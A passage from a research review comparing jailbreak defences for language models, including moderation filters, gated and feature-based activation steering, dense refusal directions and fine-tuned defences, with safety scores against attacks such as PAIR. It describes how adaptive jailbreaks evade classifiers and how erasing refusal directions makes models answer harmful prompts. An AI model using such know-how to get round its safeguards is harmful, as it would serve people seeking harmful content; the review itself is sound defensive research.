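Assogba and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much a classifier would miss. They used OpenAI's Moderation API, which detects harmful text, to block jailbreak prompts sent to four open models. Against fixed jailbreak templates and rewritten requests, the filter removed between 46% and 64% of the harm in the undefended models' replies, as measured by their safety score. Against PAIR, it removed only 22% to 27%. The Moderation API is a different classifier from WildGuard's, but a system that relied on it to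 decide when to steer would not have steered on most of the successful PAIR prompts.

Multi-turn conversations may be even harder, because Bullwinkel and colleagues' activation classifiers recognized harm less well as a conversation grew longer. REINS-Gate and CAST also rely on the model's activations, so they could fail in the same way. AlphaSteer has no threshold to evade, but it barely steers prompts whose activations resemble those of harmless ones.

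### Would it be simpler to refuse outright?

Once a classifier has flagged a prompt, a system could return a fixed refusal without running the steered model at all. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a classifier and steering may work better together than either does alone, but their conditional experiment has no classifier-only comparison. The estimated error rates show roughly what one would have found. If Phi-3 Mini had refused every flagged WildGuard prompt, refusals of unsafe prompts would have been

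0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 58.33% ≈ 89%

and over-refusal would have been about 10.7%. The gated model reached 85.9% and 9.1%, so steering behind the gate gave nearly the same result as a fixed refusal.

The same calculation is much less favourable to REINS-Gate. The gate opened for 99.3% of the disguised requests, so returning a fixed refusal whenever it opened would have cut harmful replies to about 0.6%, whereas gated steering left them at 26.7%. Over-refusal on the matched safe prompts would have risen from 4.67% to about 7.8%. Most of the benefit on these prompts came from detecting the harmful requests, and steering often failed to prevent a harmful reply after the gate had opened.

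Assogba and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly but did not combine them. The table gives safety scores out of 100 for the moderation filter and CC-Delta, with a limit on how many points any measure of general ability could lose.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Moderation filter on prompts | CC-Delta, up to 10 points lost | CC-Delta, up to 25 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
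| Gemma 2 2B | PAIR | 22.0 | 39.1 | 29.6 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 19.4 | 38.5 | 25.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 17.3 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 17.3 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 62.9 |

Within the 10-point limit, the filter was safer than steering on all four models. It was also safer against the fixed and rewritten jailbreaks, scoring between 78.9 and 84.3, while CC-Delta scored between 63.3 and 74.1. Under PAIR, steering overtook the filter only when Assogba and colleagues accepted larger losses, and on Gemma 2 9B it did not do so even with a 25-point limit. With no limit on losses, steering scored nearly 99 or above on every model, which the filter cannot do because its strength is fixed.

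The comparison somewhat favors the filter because Assogba and colleagues took its scores for general ability from the undefended model, so harmless prompts that the filter would wrongly block do not count against it. Filtering the model's replies instead of the prompts worked slightly better against PAIR on three of the four models. Assogba and colleagues regard classifiers and steering as complementary, since a classifier works with any model and steering can protect better against attacks that adapt.

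Steering only flagged prompts can still be useful, because a steered model may answer a harmless question that was flagged by mistake. With REINS applied to every prompt, the model refused only 22% of the matched safe prompts. Developers could also steer only in borderline cases, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, and refuse outright when the classifier is confident. This would use steering's adjustable strength, but it needs to be tested against a classifier alone.

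O'Brien and colleagues note that many deployed systems already include prompt classifiers, so a gate might add little overhead. But they argue that researchers need to understand and address the losses from feature steering before anyone can deploy it. Ding and colleagues say that practical use of REINS would require monitoring, other safeguards and further tests for false alarms and over-refusal. The experiments on gated steering so far are research tests on open models.

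## Feature steering against a single refusal direction

Finding a refusal direction takes far less work than finding a refusal feature, because it doesn't require training a sparse autoencoder. That training is worthwhile only if steering with the feature protects better against jailbreaks than steering with the direction, or protects equally well with less damage to the model.

### What a fair comparison needs

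Any steering method can protect a model if it is applied strongly enough. When Assogba and colleagues set no limit on the damage to general ability, their feature method (CC-Delta) and two dense methods all reached safety scores between 97.5 and 99.6 out of 100 on all four models. IFEval scores fell from 66 or more to 36 or less. Because the methods are about equally safe at full strength, researchers need to compare them at settings that reduce general ability by the same amount.

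The methods should also steer the same model at the same layer, learn from the same prompts, face the same attacks and get the same tuning effort. Dense vectors need tuning too, which is easy to neglect. Finding a refusal direction involves a search over layers and token positions. He and colleagues, for example, rejected any candidate that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of 0.1 or more (0 means identical predictions). If researchers search carefully for a feature but take a dense vector from a default layer, their results will partly reflect the difference in tuning effort.

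*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues similarly that a feature method is unconvincing if researchers compare it only with an arbitrary dense baseline or at an unmatched default strength. Its experiments match a feature method against the refusal direction in two ways. But they switch features off, so they are more relevant to weakening a behaviour than to amplifying refusal.

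Two of the main studies of feature steering as a defence do not compare it with steering along a single refusal direction. O'Brien and colleagues compared feature clamping against a system prompt and attention steering. In their main comparison, Ding and colleagues tested REINS against four other methods, all of which steer with autoencoder features.

### AxBench: simple baselines ahead of features

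The best-known evidence against features comes from a benchmark on general topics. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested many steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with 500 concepts. The task is to make the model work a given concept, such as baseball, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

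score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so weak steering that never brings in the concept and strong steering that produces gibberish both score 0. This goes some way towards comparing methods at equal loss of usefulness, because a method can't score well just by steering harder.

Averaged over both models and two layers in each, asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894. A difference-in-means vector, computed the same way as the refusal direction, scored 0.239, modestly ahead of autoencoder features at 0.165.

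It is debatable how far AxBench's results apply to refusal. Mentioning baseball is a different task from declining a request, and none of the 500 tests involved a jailbreak. AxBench also steered with one feature per concept and relied on automatic descriptions of what each feature meant. The dense vector was computed from examples of the concept, so it did not depend on such descriptions.

A second negative result, this one on refusal, concerns the method introduced in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2025). Sparse activation steering compares a model's feature activations on paired prompts that show a behaviour and its opposite, and keeps the features specific to each side. On Gemma 2 models, it could strengthen or weaken several behaviours. However, Assogba and colleagues report that it had little effect on refusal, the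 behaviour closest to jailbreak resistance, and that it required researchers to recast questions as multiple choice. That format may explain the weak effect, since multiple-choice instructions can suppress refusal even without steering. The result also covers only one way of choosing features, and does not show that a dense vector from the same prompts would have done better.

### Was the problem the features or the choice of features?

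Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Their explanation is the difference between input features and output features, and they propose a quick test for the second kind. For each feature, they find the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most promotes when they project it onto the model's vocabulary. They then amplify the feature strongly on the neutral opening "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely:

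P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of the best-ranked token

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

One of their features promotes the token "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount gave a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another activates on the word "primary" and has an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over.

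Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with low output scores. The table shows their results next to the scores Wu and colleagues published.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector learned with weak supervision) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
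| Features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With filtering, features beat the difference-in-means vector at both layers and came close to or passed ReFT-r1. Scores were about three times as high as in the original test.

Filtering explains only part of that rise. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared in the rerun before any filtering, and at layer 20 a little under a third did. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions from the same datasets, or that the judge is unstable. Either cause could also have raised the dense methods' scores if they had been rerun, but Arad and colleagues copied those scores from the original paper. AxBench also ties each concept to one feature, so filtering out a feature apparently removes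 its concept from the average, while the rival methods' scores cover all the concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen address the same problem by relabelling the features. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature of Gemma 2 9B to the user-assigned tag that its activity best predicted. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites' topics, steering with these features then worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still worked better. Performance dropped only modestly when they removed Arad and colleagues' output score from their feature selection. That suggests that bad descriptions caused much of the features' poor results in AxBench, since a feature labelled with the wrong concept fails the test however well it steers. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature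 steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is less useful in production than in research.

Features are usually chosen by statistical score, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the highest-scoring features did not give the best steering. Features similar to the direction a trained classifier uses to detect the behaviour worked about as well as the highest-scoring ones, possibly because an autoencoder often splits one concept into several features.

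These replies weaken AxBench as an argument against feature steering in general, but they don't show that features are better for refusal. Arad and colleagues' filter might even be a poor way to choose refusal features, because it selects for an immediate effect on particular tokens. In Gemma 2, almost no features in the first half of the network had high output scores, yet O'Brien and colleagues caused refusals in Phi-3 Mini by steering a feature in the first fifth of its layers.

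### CC-Delta against dense steering

The CC-Delta study comes closest to a fair test of jailbreak resistance. Assogba and colleagues tested four chat models against twelve fixed jailbreaks, six that wrap the request in a template and six that rewrite it. They also ran PAIR. They chose the features using only five of the template jailbreaks and held out the other seven fixed ones.

Their main dense baseline is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The original version averages the difference between a model's activations on pairs of answers that show opposite behaviours. Assogba and colleagues adapted it to their own data:

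v = mean(h on the plain harmful request) − mean(h on the whole jailbreak prompt)

Here h is a residual-stream vector, and the averages run over the tokens of the prompt. CAA learned from the same pairs as CC-Delta and steered at the same layer. The second baseline, LinearAcT, learns a multiplier and an offset for each entry of the activation vector, so that jailbreak activations resemble those on the plain request. It acts on all layers.

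When MMLU, IFEval and fluency could each fall by no more than 10 points, the safety scores on the fixed jailbreaks were these:

| Model | No steering | CC-Delta | CAA | LinearAcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 68.8 |

CC-Delta scored highest on every model, though sometimes narrowly. It beat the better dense method by 2.9 points on Gemma 2 2B, 0.4 on Gemma 2 9B, 6.7 on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen. On Qwen, LinearAcT kept slightly more general ability (an average of 81.6 against 79.5), so neither is clearly better there. CC-Delta was also consistent across models, closing between 20% and 37% of the gap to a perfect safety score on each, whereas CAA closed 32% on Gemma 2 9B and none on Llama.

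The Llama result needs some caution. CAA's best setting within the limit hardly affected the model, leaving safety, IFEval and MMLU almost the same as without steering. Assogba and colleagues report that CAA's results on Llama jump abruptly from one strength to the next, so a finer search between those strengths might have found some gain.

The tuning favours CC-Delta in two other ways. For three of the models, Assogba and colleagues chose the layer that suited CC-Delta best and used it for CAA too, though CAA might have worked better at a different layer. CC-Delta also has two settings to tune, the number of features and the steering strength, while CAA has only strength. The extra setting gives developers finer control, but it also gives CC-Delta more opportunities to score well by chance.

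Comparing whole curves of safety against ability, Assogba and colleagues found that CC-Delta preserved MMLU, IFEval and fluency better than CAA in 11 of 12 cases (three measures on four models). The exception was MMLU on Llama, where the two were equal. The finding describes the curves as a whole and does not hold at every point. On Gemma 2 9B with the 10-point limit, for instance, CAA kept 73.1 on IFEval and CC-Delta 71.9. The difference is clearest for MMLU at full strength:

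| Model | MMLU, no steering | CC-Delta, no limit | CAA, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 56.8 | 51.8 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 41.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 64.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 73.4 | 63.9 |

On both Gemma models, CAA lowered MMLU accuracy to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while CC-Delta preserved much of the models' knowledge. The two methods had almost the same safety scores at these settings.

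CC-Delta's advantage was greater on jailbreaks that the methods had not learned from. On the five familiar wrappers, CAA did better than CC-Delta on Gemma 2 9B. On the seven unseen attacks, CC-Delta beat both dense methods on all four models, and Llama's general ability collapsed under CAA. One plausible reason is that a vector averaged over the whole jailbreak prompt captures the style of the particular templates, which does not help against a new attack.

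Assogba and colleagues tested this idea in part by giving CAA the same token matching as CC-Delta, so that it compared only the tokens of the request. With this change, CAA no longer improved safety on Llama at any steering strength. They suspect that CAA's dense average loses the information it needs when the other jailbreak tokens are left out. On this evidence, the gain comes from combining matched tokens with a dictionary, because dropping either one made the results worse.

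### Attacks that adapt to the model

Against PAIR, which had up to twenty turns to refine each prompt, CC-Delta did better than CAA on every model at both the 10-point and 25-point limits on ability loss. However, the two methods did not always reduce ability equally under the same limit. On Llama, average ability stayed at 80.7 with CAA but fell to 71.4 with CC-Delta at the 25-point limit.

The two methods can be matched more closely by pairing settings that left the models with similar average ability. In this table, the CAA settings all come from the 25-point limit, as do the CC-Delta settings for the Gemma models. The CC-Delta settings for the other two models come from the 10-point limit.

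| Model | CC-Delta: safety | CC-Delta: ability | CAA: safety | CAA: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.5 | 64.1 | 48.4 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.1 | 76.9 | 22.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 79.6 | 18.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.4 | 80.9 | 27.5 | 78.0 |

CC-Delta was 9 to 19 points safer than dense steering on every model, with ability within three points. This is the study's strongest evidence for features over dense steering, since the margins on fixed jailbreaks were often small. Protection was still poor on three of the models, where a safety score of about 35 means that PAIR got much of the harmful content from them.

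Stronger steering closes that gap, but with a large tradeoff. With a 50-point limit, CC-Delta scored between 77.2 and 92.9. CAA scored 93.9 on Gemma 2 2B, slightly above CC-Delta's 92.9, but only 39.3 on Gemma 2 9B, 40.2 on Llama and 62.3 on Qwen.

### Fine-tuned defences

Assogba and colleagues also trained two defences into the models' weights. The first was circuit breakers, which disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content. The second, latent adversarial training (LAT), adds small adversarial changes to the model's activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely despite them. Both used about twice as much training data as CC-Delta, so Assogba and colleagues treat them as reference points rather than direct competitors.

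| Model | Defence | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Circuit breakers | 83.2 | 46.3 | 56.5 | 0.9 |
| | LAT | 91.3 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breakers | 87.4 | 35.0 | 72.0 | 3.3 |
| | LAT | 99.3 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 74.3 | 85.3 | 68.4 | 99.4 |
| | LAT | 99.8 | 17.4 | 58.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Circuit breakers | 86.2 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
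| | LAT | 79.5 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 100.0 |

All but one of these safety scores are well above what CC-Delta reached within the 10-point limit. The exception is circuit breakers on Llama, which scored 74.3 against CC-Delta's 74.1 but lost no points on IFEval or MMLU, whereas CC-Delta lost 7 on IFEval. On Qwen, LAT scored 9 points higher than CC-Delta on safety and followed instructions better. On Gemma 2 9B, CC-Delta matched LAT's safety only at full strength, where it did worse on all three measures of ability.

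Assogba and colleagues consider CC-Delta a better choice than LAT on Llama, with comparable safety and much better ability. In the published full-strength results, CC-Delta did score higher than LAT on IFEval (29.4 against 17.4) and MMLU (64.4 against 58.7), but it scored lower on fluency (0.0 against 31.6).

They rank circuit breakers lowest overall because fluency fell to nearly zero on three models. That seems harsh, since they rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are supposed to garble. On Qwen, circuit breakers raised safety by 33 points while lowering IFEval by 3 and MMLU by 1, which may be a good tradeoff for anyone who doesn't mind broken text in place of a refusal. On the Gemma models the loss was larger, with IFEval falling by 19 and 46 points.

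The main argument for steering here is that a developer can adjust a steering vector at any time, whereas a fine-tuned model has one fixed balance between safety and ability. The argument applies to dense vectors as much as to features.

### Two ways of choosing one vector

Because CC-Delta shifts its features by fixed amounts, it adds the same dense vector at every steered token. Comparing it with CAA therefore means comparing two vectors, and a short calculation shows how they are related.

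Each activation h is the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error e:

h = W_dec z + b_dec + e

Averaging over the plain prompts, doing the same for the jailbreaks, and subtracting cancels b_dec and leaves the CAA vector:

v_CAA = W_dec Δ_all + (mean e on plain prompts − mean e on jailbreaks)

Here Δ_all lists the average change in every feature over the whole prompt. The CC-Delta vector, α W_dec(m ⊙ Δ), includes only the selected features and uses only the tokens of the request. CC-Delta thus starts from nearly the same sum but drops most of it, including the error term, and keeps the features that change consistently.

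An invented example shows why that might help. Suppose jailbreaks weaken a refusal feature by 2, strengthen a role-play feature by 3 and strengthen a formatting feature by 4, and the three decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The dense difference has a length of √(2² + 3² + 4²) ≈ 5.4, and its cosine similarity with refusal is 2 / 5.4 ≈ 0.37. Using it to steer the model 6 units towards refusal also moves the activations a combined 15 units along the role-play and formatting directions. Selecting only the refusal feature would avoid this extra movement.

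Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, argue that varied training data leaves irrelevant features in dense vectors. They use an autoencoder to clean the vector rather than replace it, which leaves little distinction between feature steering and dense steering.

Clamping and REINS still differ from steering with a single refusal direction, because the change they make to the activations depends on the token or the prompt. None of the studies described here compares either method with a well-tuned refusal direction at the same level of side effects.

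### Many directions, one control

Joad and colleagues found that, for refusal and over-refusal, it makes very little difference which vector is added.

They tested their 11 refusal directions on 200 prompts, in four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused, and harmless prompts that it answered. The unsteered model is therefore right on exactly half of the prompts. Steering improves on this only if it adds more refusals of harmful prompts than of harmless ones.

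None of the dense directions did that well enough to be useful. At steering strengths where the model refused nearly every harmful prompt, accuracy across three models stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Joad and colleagues also built a direction for each category from autoencoder features, by averaging the decoder directions of the 10 features that best separated correct refusals from correct answers. For four of the categories, the table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless ones refused.

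| Kind of refusal | Gemma 2 9B, dense | Gemma 2 9B, features | Llama 3 8B, dense | Llama, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% | 86% / 96% |
| Help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 59% / 98% |
| Professional advice | 100% / 100% | 97% / 86% | 100% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Unanswerable questions | 96% / 93% | 96% / 84% | 97% / 93% | 88% / 100% |

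Averaged over all 11 categories, accuracy on Gemma was 50.1% with dense directions and 52.3% with features. On Llama, it was 50.3% with dense directions and 44.4% with features. The features did worse than no steering there because they made the model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The Llama dictionary came from Llama 3.1, so a mismatch with the steered model may partly explain this. Directions built from random features had much weaker effects.

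The table shows strengths at which the model refused almost everything, so it could not reveal differences between directions. Joad and colleagues also varied the strength from weak to nearly saturated and report that the directions followed broadly the same trade-off, although refusal rose a little more gradually with the directions for vague or unsupported requests. They describe steering as a single control knob for refusal.

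Removing directions gave a different result. After the direction for one category of safety refusal was erased, the models answered only 1.8% to 14.1% of the harmful prompts they had previously refused, depending on the model. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised this to 87.1% on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma. A model probably has several routes to refusal, so pushing along any one of them is enough to cause a refusal, but preventing refusals requires blocking them all.

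*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes the same redundancy geometrically, using refusal cones. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basis directions, with no negative weights. If r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular directions in a refusal cone, then r₁ + r₂ also controls refusal, although its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.71. Two research groups could therefore find quite different directions that both control refusal.

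*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) further supports this. It studies several methods for computing refusal vectors and finds that the vectors act through much the same parts of the model. Setting a random 40% of a vector's entries to zero left most of its effect intact, so the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many entries. Each vector's most important entries overlapped across methods more than chance would predict, while the rest differed.

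### Does this contradict CC-Delta?

If every refusal direction gives the same trade-off, CC-Delta should not beat a dense vector, but part of this conflict disappears when refusal is separated from other effects. Joad and colleagues measured only refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, whereas CC-Delta's clearest gains were in MMLU, fluency and resistance to unfamiliar attacks. A cone contains many vectors that cause refusal equally well but can differ in their other effects. On this reading, the dictionary helps find a vector with fewer side effects, while the refusal trade-off stays roughly the same.

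The over-refusal results fit that reading fairly well. Assogba and colleagues describe CC-Delta as competitive with or better than CAA at most settings on OR-Bench's harmless prompts, which is a weaker claim than the one they make for unseen attacks.

The two studies also steered along different kinds of vector. Joad and colleagues contrasted prompts that call for a refusal with prompts that don't, as Arditi and colleagues did. For both CC-Delta and CAA, Assogba and colleagues compared harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak. A vector built from that comparison represents the effect of a jailbreak, and it may restore the model's caution without lying in the refusal cone. Their safety score does not settle this, because it counts any reply without useful harmful content as safe, whether or not the model refused.

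CC-Delta has therefore beaten CAA, a dense vector, but has not been shown to beat the refusal direction. The comparison could matter most on Llama 3.1 8B, where CAA was weakest. When Sheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to every prompt on that model, it resisted all of their jailbreaks. This also severely impaired the model on harmless prompts, but at lower strengths the vector might compete better with CC-Delta than CAA did. To test this, researchers would need to choose the refusal direction's layer and token position as carefully as CC-Delta's features, then compare the two methods at the same loss of ability on attacks not used to develop either.
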